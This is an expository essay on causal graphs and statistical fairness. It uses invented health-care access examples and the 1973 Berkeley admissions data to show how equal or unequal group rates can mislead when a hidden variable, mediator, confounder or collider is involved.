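# Causal graphs, hidden access to care and the fairness of treatment rates

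## How equal treatment rates can hide unequal access to care

A treatment rate is the share of a group that receives a treatment, or another favourable decision such as a loan, a university place or release on bail. Comparing treatment rates is a common way to check whether an institution deals fairly with two groups that differ in race, sex, Indigenous status or another protected attribute. The check requires only each person's group and the decision they got, whether a doctor, a committee or a computer program made it. Researchers on algorithmic fairness, who study decisions that software makes or supports, call equal treatment rates statistical parity, or demographic parity.

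Equal treatment rates show that each group gets treatment equally often, but they don't show why. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if something were different, has two tools for studying the reasons. A structural causal model is a set of equations for how each variable comes about. A causal graph is a drawing of those equations, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Both are most useful when an important variable is unrecorded. In health care, that variable is often access, meaning who manages to see a clinician at all.

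Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, give a short example of the problem. They measure departures from statistical parity by the size of the gap between two rates. With T = 1 for a person who receives treatment and G for the person's group, the gap is

|P(T = 1 | G = A) − P(T = 1 | G = B)|

where P(T = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a member of group A receives treatment. A gap of zero is statistical parity. Now suppose, they write, that the favourable outcome is effective treatment for some condition, that every group receives it at the same rate, and that the dataset includes all the groups. An unobserved factor may still be at work. Theirs is access to treatment, which is worse for some patients because clinicians place less trust in certain groups' use of pain medication. They connect this to structural inequality, a condition in which one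 category of people has a lower status than others and "a confluence of unequal relations in roles, functions, decisions, rights, and opportunities" keeps it that way. Where structural inequality exists, they argue, a gap of zero "may not be meaningful to the full extent".

The example takes up one paragraph of a paper that is mostly about diversity in computing. It has no numbers, and it is unclear about how access relates causally to group and treatment. The text calls access a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two variables vary together even when neither causes the other. But if clinicians distrust patients because of their group, then group membership reduces access, and access is a link in a causal chain from group to treatment. The graph's caption describes access as independent of group. A comparison of treatment rates goes wrong differently in each of these situations,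 which some invented numbers help to distinguish.

### Two groups of 1,000

Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, all with a painful condition that is either mild or severe. Group A has 400 severe cases and group B has 600. Regardless of severity, 90% of people in A and 60% in B get to see a clinician. Clinicians treat every severe case they see and no mild ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
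| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe cases | 400 | 600 |
| People who see a clinician | 900 | 600 |
| Severe cases who see a clinician, and so receive treatment | 360 | 360 |
| Treatment rate, whole group | 36% | 36% |
| Treatment rate among severe cases | 90% | 60% |
| Treatment rate in clinic records | 40% | 60% |

In group A, 90% of the 400 people with a severe condition reach a clinic, compared with 60% of the 600 in group B. This means 360 people are treated in each group, so both have a treatment rate of 36% and statistical parity holds exactly. But 240 people in B have a severe condition and receive no treatment, compared with 40 in A.

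What an analyst concludes from this depends on which data are missing. The clinicians apply the same rule to everybody, but an analyst who cannot see severity could naturally conclude that they treat B more readily. She knows that the overall treatment rates are equal, that B has worse access, and that among people who see a clinician, 40% of A and 60% of B get treatment. She might think clinicians are making up for the trouble B's members had in getting an appointment, or that they overprescribe to them, and her data are consistent with either explanation.

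A second analyst has a household survey that covers severity and treatment but not access. He finds that 90% of A's severe cases and 60% of B's get treatment, which correctly measures the size of the harm. But he is likely to conclude, wrongly, that clinicians turn away 40% of B's severe patients. A health service that acted on his report would retrain clinicians who had done nothing wrong and leave the clinics as hard to reach as before.

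An analyst who has only clinic records sees raw treatment rates of 40% against 60%, which make B look favoured. If the records include severity, she can also see that all the severe patients in both groups got treatment and none of the mild ones did. She reports that care is flawless, which is true within the clinic, but 280 untreated people never appear in her data. Selection, the statistical term for the process that determines who appears in the data, has removed exactly the people the audit was supposed to find.

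*Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025) notes that marginalised groups may face inequality in both access to hospital care and the quality of care they receive there, even in publicly funded systems. It adds that the usual summaries of differences between hospitals give little insight into how much of this inequality comes from who gets to which hospital.

### The example as equations and as a graph

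Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, set out the formal definition of a structural causal model, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four ingredients:

- the variables that the model explains;
- background variables, which stand for everything outside the model;
- one function for each explained variable, which produces its value from its causes and its background variable;
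- a probability distribution over the background variables.

For the two groups, let G be 0 for a member of A and 1 for a member of B. Let S be 1 for a severe case, C be 1 for a person who sees a clinician, and T be 1 for a person who receives treatment. A coin toss sets G. The other three equations are

S = 1 if U_S < 0.4 + 0.2 × G, otherwise 0

C = 1 if U_C < 0.9 − 0.3 × G, otherwise 0

T = S × C

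The background variables U_S and U_C are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. U_S represents whatever makes some members of a group sicker than others, and U_C represents the differences in car access, work shifts and persistence that determine which members see a clinician. A member of A has a 0.4 chance of having a severe condition and a 0.9 chance of seeing a clinician. For a member of B, both chances are 0.6. Because U_S and U_C are independent, we can multiply these chances, so the probability of having a severe condition and seeing a clinician is 0.36 in both groups.

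The graph has G on the left, S and C in the middle, one above the other, and T on the right. The only arrows run from G to S and C, and from S and C to T. A variable on a path from a cause to its effect is a mediator, so in this version severity and access are both mediators between group and treatment.

Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the strong assumptions in a causal graph are the missing arrows, which newcomers tend to get backwards. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. Here no arrow runs from G to T, which means that clinicians pay no attention to group once they are seeing a patient. No arrow runs from S to C, so severely ill people are no more likely to reach a clinic than mildly ill ones. This is unrealistic, since people in great pain usually try harder, and its only merit is that it keeps the arithmetic easy. The graph also has no dashed two-headed arrow,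 which would mark a hidden common cause. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, explain that when an analyst leaves a shared cause out of the graph, a dashed two-headed arrow must connect its effects, or the graph is wrong.

A hidden variable is a cause that the data do not record. Hiding a variable changes the graph that an analyst can draw. In the household survey, which does not record access, the chain from G through C to T becomes a single arrow from G to T. In the graph of the three remaining variables, group therefore has a direct effect on treatment, meaning one that passes through no recorded mediator. The survey analyst was right that there is a direct effect among the variables he had. But he was not justified in concluding that the clinician caused it, because an effect that is direct relative to the recorded variables can still pass through an unrecorded one,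 such as access.

The equations also determine each person's potential outcomes, which are what would happen to that person under stated circumstances, whether or not they occurred. We can compute them by holding the person's background variables fixed, setting G to the chosen group, and running the equations again. Someone with U_S = 0.3 and U_C = 0.8 would have a severe condition in either group, but would see a clinician and receive treatment in A and do neither in B. Someone with U_S = 0.5 and U_C = 0.3 would see a clinician in either group, but would have a mild condition and go untreated in A, and would have a severe condition and receive treatment in B.

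Across all the combinations, 24% of people would receive treatment in either group and 52% would receive it in neither. Another 12% would receive it only as members of A, because as members of B they would not get to a clinic. The remaining 12% would receive it only as members of B, because they would be sicker there and only then ill enough to be treated. These two sets are the same size, so the overall treatment rates match, even though treatment depends on group for almost a quarter of the population.

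No dataset could confirm that count, because it requires both potential outcomes for the same person and only one can be observed, as Plečko and Bareinboim note of a similar calculation. The 12% comes from the equations, in particular from the assumption that a person's U_S and U_C would stay the same if their group changed.

### Three causes of the same 36%

How much of a model can an analyst recover from data? A quantity is identified when it is possible to compute it from the recorded data under the stated assumptions. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, on which the distribution of potential outcomes is almost never recoverable from observational data alone. The two-group example makes a smaller version of the point by hand. Keep the treatment rates at 36% and vary what lies behind them:

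| | Unequal access | No inequality | Biased clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases (A, B) | 400, 600 | 400, 400 | 400, 600 |
| People who see a clinician (A, B) | 900, 600 | 900, 900 | 900, 900 |
| Share of the severe patients they see whom clinicians treat (A, B) | all, all | all, all | all, two thirds |
| Treatment rate, whole group (A, B) | 36%, 36% | 36%, 36% | 36%, 36% |
| Treatment rate among severe cases (A, B) | 90%, 60% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 60% |
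| Treatment rate in clinic records (A, B) | 40%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% |

An auditor who knows only each person's group and whether they were treated cannot tell these worlds apart, however large the dataset is. Adding severity rules out the world with no inequality, but it does not separate unequal access from biased clinicians. The survey analyst would see the same counts in both of those worlds, with 360 of 400 severe cases treated in group A and 360 of 600 in group B, so he was guessing when he inferred that clinicians were prejudiced.

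The last row is the most awkward for audits that use clinic records. In the world where clinicians refuse a third of B's severe patients, the treatment rates are 40% and 40%, so statistical parity holds. In the world where they treat everybody by the same rule, the rates are 40% and 60%, so it fails. An auditor who took unequal rates as a warning sign and equal rates as reassurance would be wrong both times.

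Plečko and Bareinboim make the general argument with an invented admissions example, in which two models produce the same gap in admission rates between the sexes, but the university considers sex in only one of them. The gap combines every route by which group and decision can be connected, so its size, even when it is zero, is poor evidence about any one route. They also prove that when software learns to predict from past data, forcing the gap to zero during training is almost never enough to satisfy the separate causal measures of fairness.

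If the data record only group and treatment, the treatment rate among severe cases is not identified. Suppose 360 of 1,000 people are treated. Even if the analyst knows that only severe patients get treatment, the rate among severe cases could be anywhere from 36% (if everyone is severe) to 100% (if only the treated are). Better data and further assumptions narrow these limits, called bounds, but the assumptions may be false.

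### Two paths that cancel

Why do the rates match in the world of unequal access? The paths from group to treatment push in opposite directions. B's greater severity raises its treatment rate, and its worse access lowers it. To put numbers on the two, combine each group's severity with each group's access:

| | A's access (90%) | B's access (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's severity (40%) | 36% | 24% |
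| B's severity (60%) | 54% | 36% |

The two real groups, A and B, are at opposite corners of this table, and we can get from A to B through either of the other corners. If we change access first, the rate falls 12 points, from 36% to 24%, and changing severity then brings it back to 36%. If we change severity first, the rate rises 18 points, to 54%, and changing access then brings it back to 36%. Both routes explain completely and correctly why the gap is zero, but the effect of access is 12 points on the first and 18 points on the second.

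The two answers differ because severity and access are multiplied in T = S × C. If their effects were additive, the order of the changes would not matter. Access affects the treatment rate more in a group with more severe cases. When B's access replaces A's, the loss is 30 points of access times the share of severe cases, which is 12 points if that share is 40% and 18 if it is 60%. The 6-point difference (0.2 × 0.3) is the share of people who would be severely ill at B's level of severity but not A's, and who would see a clinician at A's level of access but not B's. They would receive treatment only with B's severity and A's access together, a combination that neither real group has. If severity changes first, they gain treatment and then lose it, which adds 6 points to both the rise and the fall, whereas if access changes first, they never receive treatment. One could split the 6 points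 evenly and report a loss of 15 points, but that split is a convention.

Published formulas for splitting gaps have the same feature. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, writes the gap between two groups as two different sums, depending on which group serves as the baseline. Carey and Wu give a rule for making the parts add up. The total effect equals the effect of going from the first group to the second along some of the paths, minus the effect of going from the second group back to the first along the remaining paths. In the example, giving A's members B's access lowers their rate by 12 points, and giving B's members A's severity also lowers their rate by 12 points. The difference is zero, which matches the actual gap. An analyst who instead measures both effects from A's starting point gets a drop of 12 points and a rise of 18, which leaves 6 points unexplained.

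In practice, the order often depends on the question. A health ministry that wants to know what B would gain from access as good as A's should begin with B as it is, with its 600 severe cases, which gives a gain of 18 points. This is similar to a proposal by Jackson and VanderWeele, described in *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities*, to choose something that a policy could change, ask how much of the gap would disappear if both groups had the same distribution of it, and call the rest the residual. In the two-group example, if the measure is the treatment rate of the whole group, equal access at A's level would open a gap of 18 points where there was none, and anyone monitoring statistical parity would conclude that fairness had got worse. If the measure is the treatment rate among severe cases, the same reform closes a gap of 30 points completely. The first measure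 gives a strange result because equal rates are the wrong target for groups with unequal need.

Cancellation also occurs outside medicine. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a prediction program that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another, so the rates come out equal even though its members face a different decision rule. Both of those biases are inside the program, whereas in the pain example each step looks fair on its own, at least from inside the clinic.

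Separating severity from access is also a simplification. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) models illness as a hidden severity that changes over time and that doctors observe only through symptoms and tests. In the model, disadvantaged patients may be sicker at their first visit, may get worse faster even while in care, and may come back less often than others who are equally ill. People who start care late because they could not get it earlier will count as severe cases when they arrive. In the graph, this is an arrow from past access to present severity. Some of B's 600 severe cases might have started as mild ones that nobody treated in time. If so, the severity path cannot be attributed entirely to medical need, and so is not entirely a legitimate reason for a difference in rates.

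### Mediator or confounder

So far group membership has been a cause of access. Suppose instead that where people live explains the whole difference in access. In A, 800 people live in the city and 200 in the countryside, while in B, 200 live in the city and 800 in the countryside. Regardless of group, everyone in the city sees a clinician and half the people in the countryside do. That makes 800 + 100 = 900 people in A and 200 + 400 = 600 in B, as before. Severity still depends on group alone. If nobody recorded region, the data on group, severity, access and treatment are identical to the earlier data in every cell.

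In this graph, a dashed two-headed arrow replaces the arrow from G to C. It represents the shared cause that links group to access. Strictly speaking, region is the common cause and access passes on its influence. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template for such cases, called the standard fairness model. It classifies variables that the protected attribute may influence as mediators, and variables that vary with the attribute but are not influenced by it as confounders. Postcode is one of their examples of a confounder. Under this model, access was a mediator in the original story and is a confounder in this one.

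The effect of group membership on a person's chance of treatment depends on whether access is a mediator or is determined by region. If access is a mediator, group membership has no effect on average, since 36% of people would receive treatment whether everyone belonged to A or to B. If region determines access, changing a person's group doesn't change their access. Across both groups, 75% of people see a clinician, so 30% would receive treatment if everyone belonged to A (75% of 40%) and 45% if everyone belonged to B (75% of 60%). Group membership now has an effect of 15 points in B's favour because B's members are sicker, but the uneven spread of the groups between city and countryside conceals it.

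Adjusting for access does not settle which story is right. Adjusting means comparing people with the same value of a variable and then averaging the results. Among people who see a clinician, the treatment rates are 40% and 60%, a difference of 20 points. Among those who do not, both rates are zero. With three quarters of the weight on the first difference, the average is 15 points. This is the correct effect of group on treatment in the regional story, but if group causes access, it is an artefact of holding fixed one of the effects of group. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) makes the general point that mediation and confounding are statistically identical, since analysts measure both by how far a relationship changes when they add a third variable. Analysts can tell them apart only on conceptual grounds.

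Those grounds are usually facts about timing and history. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* reviews a related case. Socioeconomic position at birth may confound a comparison between races because it reflects what happened to earlier generations. Socioeconomic position in adulthood is often partly a result of how others have treated the person because of race. That makes it a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of what the study set out to measure. The review quotes Kaufman and Cooper's stricter view that race comes before every social and physiological measurement of a person, so in a racially stratified society all of these are downstream of race.

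The same argument applies to region. If landlords and banks kept B's members out of the city, then group membership caused where they live, region is a mediator, and the effect of group on treatment is zero again. Recording region would not resolve this either, because data on where people live don't show how they came to live there. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, therefore advises researchers to choose what they adjust for from causal assumptions and not purely from the data. The advice is sound, but people in a dispute over discrimination often disagree about those assumptions.

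The label also determines whether stricter fairness tests detect the unequal access. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes causal statistical parity, which splits the gap into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through mediators and a spurious part that runs through common causes. It requires each part to be zero, whereas ordinary statistical parity requires only that they sum to zero. In the regional story, the stricter test detects the problem because severity belongs to the indirect part and access to the spurious part, and neither part is zero. But if group causes access, severity and access are both mediators. Their effects cancel inside the indirect part and the other two parts are zero, so the example passes the stricter test even though 240 of B's severe cases are still untreated.

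To detect unequal access behind equal treatment rates, an analyst has to separate the paths within the indirect effect. Carey and Wu discuss these as path-specific effects, since a single figure for everything that runs through mediators combines acceptable paths with unfair ones. Someone then has to judge which paths are acceptable. Most people would accept treating a group more often because its illness is more severe, but not treating it less often because it has less access to care. That judgement is easy here, but it gets harder when past access is among the causes of present severity.

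### When the hidden variable has nothing to do with group

In the remaining case, described in the caption to Kuhlman and colleagues' graph, access affects treatment but is independent of group. Suppose severity is the same in both groups, all 2,000 people now need treatment, and half of each group has good access. If everyone with good access is treated and no one else is, the treatment rate is 50% in both groups. Access is still hidden and still determines who gets care, but it does so equally in A and B, so it cannot create a difference between them or hide one. Many people are going without treatment, which is a serious failing of the health service, but the comparison of the groups is accurate.

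A comparison of treatment rates between groups A and B stops being accurate when the analyst looks only at people with a diagnosis on file. Suppose everyone with good access has a diagnosis, but people with poor access have one only if they belong to A, whose employers run a screening programme. All 1,000 members of A then have a diagnosis, and 500 of them receive treatment. In B, only the 500 people with good access have a diagnosis, and all of them receive treatment. The treatment rates among diagnosed patients are 50% in A and 100% in B, so an auditor would report a large bias in favour of B that does not exist.

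Diagnosis here is a collider, a variable that two or more others affect, so called because their arrows meet there. Group and access are unrelated in the population, but they are closely related among people with a diagnosis, because every diagnosed member of B has good access, while diagnosis in A does not depend on access. This is why Carey and Wu warn against conditioning on a collider (restricting the data to one of its values, or adjusting for it). Ho's rule for estimating effects is to generally adjust for confounders and to leave mediators and colliders alone. If the auditor follows this rule and counts everyone, diagnosed or not, the hidden variable does not distort the audit.

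The rule is hard to follow with clinic records because they contain only people who saw a clinician, so the data are already restricted before any analysis begins. In the original two-group example, access did not depend on severity, so the patients in the records were as ill, on average, as the groups they came from, and the clinic rates of 40% and 60% matched the true shares of severe cases. They would no longer match if severity affected access. If B's 600 appointments had all gone to its 600 severe cases, every severely ill member of B would have received treatment, against 90% in A, and the clinic records would have shown a treatment rate of 100% for B and 40% for A.

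## Berkeley admissions in 1973: a hidden cause of both department and decision

In the example of the two groups in pain, equal treatment rates concealed unequal access. By contrast, the graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men and women at clearly different rates in 1973, yet the usual conclusion is that nobody there discriminated against women. That conclusion holds only if no hidden variable affects both which department people apply to and whether they get in.

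Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments. Berkeley admitted 3,738 of the 8,442 men, or 44%, and 1,494 of the 4,321 women, or 35%. If sex had made no difference to the chance of admission, about 277 more women would have got in, and a shortfall of that size almost never happens by chance. Bickel and his co-authors call this kind of association "bias" and reserve "discrimination" for decisions influenced by the applicant's sex when sex has no bearing on qualifications. The shortfall shows bias in this sense, but it does not by itself show discrimination, which is a claim about causes.

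### The gap disappears within departments

Each department's faculty largely decided whom to admit, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible and found hardly any. Sixteen departments had no women applicants or turned nobody away. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 26 in all, and six admitted significantly fewer men, a shortfall of 64.

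The explanation was that the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard to get into. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The article illustrates the effect with two invented departments, machismatics and social warfare. Machismatics has 400 male and 200 female applicants and admits half of each. Social warfare has 150 male and 450 female applicants and admits a third of each. Although each department admits men and women at the same rate, the university as a whole admits 45% of men and 38% of women.

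This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the combined data vanishes or reverses within the subgroups. To allow for it, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied there. The products add up to 1,433, and Berkeley admitted 1,493 women, 60 more. They concluded that the committees were fair on the whole, with a small bias in favour of women in 1973 and little sign of bias in the four years before. They attributed the overall gap to earlier stages of education, which steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

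Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from their statistics textbook, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications:

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
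| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *The Book of Why*, overstate the pattern when they write that department after department favoured women. Departments C and E admitted women at a lower rate than men, and in most of the 85 departments the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But no department in the table looks like the source of a 15-point gap against women.

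### Two kinds of direct effect

The usual causal graph of the case has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission, so department is a mediator. Pearl and Mackenzie identify discrimination with the direct effect of sex on admission. They cite a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal.

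There are two common ways to make "everything else equal" precise. Let G be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, let D be the department, and let Y be 1 if the applicant gets in. The controlled direct effect in department d is

CDE(d) = P(Y = 1 | do(G = 1), do(D = d)) − P(Y = 1 | do(G = 0), do(D = d))

The notation do(D = d) means setting the department to d for everybody, whatever they would have chosen. In Pearl and Mackenzie's version of the experiment, everyone has to apply to history, and a coin toss determines the sex that each applicant reports on the form. The controlled direct effect is the difference in admission rates between applicants who report being women and those who report being men. It is defined separately for each department, which is useful if one department favours men and another favours women.

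Pearl and Mackenzie also point out that this experiment is odd, because Joe, who has always wanted to be an engineer, would be sending the history department top marks in electromagnetic waves and a poor mark in European nationalism. We would learn little from the committee's reaction to Joe about how it treats its usual applicants.

The natural direct effect avoids this by leaving people in the departments they would have chosen and changing only the sex that the committee sees. For a change from sex g to sex g′, it is

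NDE = P(Y = 1 with sex g′ and the department chosen under sex g) − P(Y = 1 with sex g)

The first term combines two circumstances that never occur together, so no experiment that simply assigns sex and department can measure it. Pearl's mediation formula nevertheless computes it from ordinary data, provided that the graph has no hidden common causes and every department has applicants of both sexes:

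NDE = Σ_d [P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = g′) − P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = g)] × P(D = d | G = g)

The formula averages the differences in admission rates within departments, weighting each department by its share of the applicants of sex g.

According to the formula, if the women applying to the six departments had kept their choice of departments but the committees had treated them as men, their admission rate would have stayed at 30%, so the effect is zero. If the men had kept their choice and the committees had treated them as women, their rate would have risen by 7 points, from 44.5% to 51.5%. Freedman and colleagues weight the departments by all applicants together and get 39% for men and 43% for women, a difference of 4 points. All three calculations use the same twelve admission rates. They differ mostly because of department A, which received 31% of the men's applications and 6% of the women's,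 and where the women's admission rate was 20 points higher than the men's.

The zero is an average in which the women's lead in department A cancels their smaller deficits in C and E, where many more of them applied. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues warn in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) that a natural direct effect of zero does not show that each department was fair. Bickel and colleagues had made the same point about their own measure, using two hypothetical departments. If machismatics admitted 50 too few women and social warfare admitted 50 too many, the campus total would show nothing wrong.

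### Which paths are fair

A path-specific effect extends the natural direct effect to any set of paths in a graph. The analyst switches the group along the chosen paths, leaves it unchanged along the others, and works out how the decision would change. In the Berkeley graph, switching sex only along the arrow to admission gives the natural direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues describe fairness criteria based on this idea, by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser in 2018 and by Silvia Chiappa in 2019. Under these criteria, Berkeley's direct path is unfair and the path through department is fair. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form makes no exception for the path through department. In this graph it implies equal overall admission rates, so Berkeley would fail it because of where women applied.

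Pearl and Mackenzie excuse the path through department because Berkeley did not control the pressures that kept women out of technical fields. This is reasonable for what happened in primary schools, but less convincing if a department was known for treating its women students badly or wrote its prospectus for men. A more detailed graph could have one path from sex to department through taste for the subject and another through the department's reputation, and an analyst could call only the second unfair. But to compute the effect along that path, she would need data on reputation, which the Berkeley table doesn't have.

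### Kruskal's objection

Pearl and Mackenzie recount that after the article came out, William Kruskal, a statistician at the University of Chicago, wrote to Bickel that it did not clear Berkeley of discrimination. Kruskal argued that an applicant's department and the admission decision might share an unmeasured cause, such as state of residence. He invented a university whose two departments accept every in-state man and every out-of-state woman, and reject everybody else. Every decision there depends on the applicant's sex, but the numbers of men and women each department accepts and rejects can match those in an example where nobody discriminates.

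This can happen in machismatics and social warfare. Suppose 200 of the 400 men who apply to machismatics live in the state and 100 of the 200 women live outside it. Kruskal's rule then admits half of each sex. If 50 of the 150 men who apply to social warfare live in the state and 150 of the 450 women live outside it, the rule admits a third of each sex. Bickel and colleagues had presented the same numbers of applicants and admissions as absolutely fair.

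Bickel replied that adjusting for department, the unit that makes the decision, was different from adjusting for residence, a criterion that the unit might use. But he also asked, "What do we mean by bias?" and Pearl and Mackenzie think he did not sound confident. His distinction helps identify who is responsible for a decision. It does not help in comparing the men and women who apply to one department, because they may be different sorts of applicant, whoever makes the decision.

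Kruskal called the problem "perhaps insoluble". Pearl and Mackenzie argue that Bickel compared people who had chosen the same department, when the question was what would happen if someone held the department fixed. The two comparisons agree if department and admission have no hidden common cause, but can give results with opposite signs if they have one.

### A department with equal admission rates

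Kruskal's rule favours some women and penalises others, so it's hard to say which sex it harms. An example where the effect runs in one direction is clearer. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university, and each sex has 500 strong candidates and 500 weak ones. One department receives applications from 300 strong men and 300 weak men. It has a reputation for being hard on women, so only 160 strong women and 40 weak women apply to it. Everyone else applies to other departments.

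| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 300 | 160 |
| Strong applicants who get in | 240 (80%) | 96 (60%) |
| Weak applicants | 300 | 40 |
| Weak applicants who get in | 60 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| All applicants | 600 | 200 |
| All who get in | 300 (50%) | 100 (50%) |

The committee is 20 percentage points less likely to admit a strong woman than a strong man, and 10 points less likely to admit a weak woman than a weak man. If it had treated the 200 women as men, it would have admitted 136 of them (80% of the 160 strong women and 20% of the 40 weak women) instead of 100, so discrimination kept out 36 women. The department still admits half the men and half the women, so an analyst with data only on sex, department and decision would find no difference, and the mediation formula would give this department a contribution of zero. The controlled direct effect, which assumes that everybody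 at the university applies to this department, is −15 points, because the committee would admit 50% of all the men and 35% of all the women.

Department is a collider here because sex and strength both affect who applies. Sex and strength are unrelated across the whole university, but 80% of the women who apply to this department are strong, compared with 50% of the men. Adjusting for department blocks the path from sex through department to admission, but opens one from sex to department, back to strength, and on to admission. Leaving department out would bring back the original paradox. The remedy is to record strength and adjust for it too, as Kruskal wanted to do with residence.

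A hidden variable must have a large effect to hide this much bias. If 60% of the women who applied had been strong instead of 80%, the same committee would have admitted 40% of them, and the 10-point gap would have revealed the bias. Self-selection can also make a fair committee look biased. If this committee had used the men's rates for everybody, it would have admitted 68% of the women and 50% of the men. Berkeley's department A admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. Those figures could have come from a committee that favoured women, a fair committee with unusually strong women applicants, or even a committee that was harder on women.

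Bickel and colleagues begin by assuming that the men and women who apply in a given discipline are equally qualified, because otherwise differences in qualifications could explain any difference in admission. They considered checking this against examination scores and undergraduate grades, but decided that the practical difficulties were enormous. Later in the article they describe the assumption as clearly false in its most extensive sense, because women had less preparation in mathematics. Their finding that the committees were fair therefore depends on an assumption they partly disbelieved.

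### A test that allows for the hidden cause

Bhadane and colleagues allow for a hidden common cause of department and admission, and ask whether the data could still reveal discrimination. They rule out some arrows by timing, since a decision in the spring cannot affect where someone applied in the winter. They also assume that sex shares no hidden cause with department or admission, and that selection into the dataset creates no associations.

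If there is no discrimination, the graph has no arrow from sex to admission. Sex then affects admission only through department and shares no hidden cause with either, which makes it an instrumental variable, or instrument. Researchers usually use an instrument, such as the chance assignment of a case to a judge, to measure the effect of something else, and they have to assume that the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome. Bhadane and colleagues instead test that assumption as a hypothesis.

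In 1995 Pearl derived a condition that all data from such a graph must satisfy. For Berkeley it is

max_d Σ_y max_g P(D = d, Y = y | G = g) ≤ 1

For each department, this comes down to two requirements, one of which is

P(D = d, Y = 1 | G = 0) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | G = 1) ≤ 1

The first term is the share of all men who apply to department d and get in. The second is the share of all women who apply there and are turned down. The other requirement is the same, with men and women swapped.

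Suppose department d ignores sex. Then each person in the whole pool, including those who don't apply to d, either would or would not get in there, regardless of sex. Let q be the share who would get in. Sex and admission have no hidden cause in common, so q is the same for men and women. The men who apply to d and get in are among those who would get in, so they make up at most q of all men. The women who apply and are rejected are among those who would not get in, so they make up at most 1 − q of all women. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1, however the hidden variable affects people's choice of department.

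For the sum to exceed 1, a very large share of applicants must apply to one department. Suppose 70% of all male applicants apply to department d and get in, and 40% of all female applicants apply to d and are rejected. The sum is 1.1, so the department cannot be ignoring sex. The excess of 0.1 also means that if everyone applied to d, the women's admission rate would be at least 10 percentage points below the men's.

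Bhadane and colleagues prove that when data on two sexes, two decisions and a finite number of departments satisfy the inequalities, the data could have come from a model without discrimination. They call fairness "undecidable" in this case because models with discrimination may fit the data equally well.

They also show that several definitions of fairness lead to the same test. One requires that there be no arrow from sex to admission, and a weaker one requires only that every controlled direct effect be zero. Suppose a department tosses a coin for each applicant, and admits men on heads and women on tails. It meets the weaker requirement because both sexes have a 50% chance of admission, but it fails the stricter one because each applicant's outcome depends on their sex as well as the coin. No amount of data on sex, department and decision would distinguish this department from one that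 tosses a coin and ignores sex.

Bhadane and colleagues used the Berkeley data for the six largest departments. They began with a prior that gave equal weight to every possible set of probabilities for the combinations of sex, department and decision, and updated it with the counts. They then drew a million sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, all of which satisfied the inequalities. They report a probability of at least 99.9996% that the inequalities hold, and conclude that the data are not enough to determine whether Berkeley was fair.

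### Why Berkeley could not fail the test

The conclusion is right, but the million draws add almost nothing to it. The men who apply to a department and get in cannot outnumber the men who apply to it, and the same is true of the women who apply and fail. So if the share of men who apply to a department and the share of women who apply to it add up to less than 1, the inequalities hold for that department whatever its committee does. At Berkeley the shares were:

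| Department | Share of men applying there | Share of women applying there | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 37% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 22% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 44% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 36% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 32% |

The largest sum is 44%, for department C. C would have passed comfortably even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The same is true of the other five departments, so the number of applications to each department determined the result, regardless of whom the committees admitted.

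Bhadane and colleagues also give bounds on the controlled direct effect that allow for a hidden cause. In department C, the effect of being a woman could be anything from −81 to +74 percentage points. The range is wide because most people never applied to C, and the table doesn't show how its committee would have treated them. The width is always 200 points minus the sum of the percentages of women and men who applied to the department, or 156 points for C. A department can fail the test only if that sum is above 100%, so more than half of at least one sex must apply there, which is very unlikely at a university with 101 departments.

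The same difficulty affects their second dataset, of 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university. The university awarded the distinction cum laude to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women, and the gap remained when the analysts compared students within the same field. This would count as unfair if no hidden cause affected both field and distinction. If there is such a cause, the inequalities hold and the fairness of the awards is again undecidable. But distinctions are so rare that the inequalities could be violated only if more than 93% of the women, or more than 96% of the men, were in a single field.

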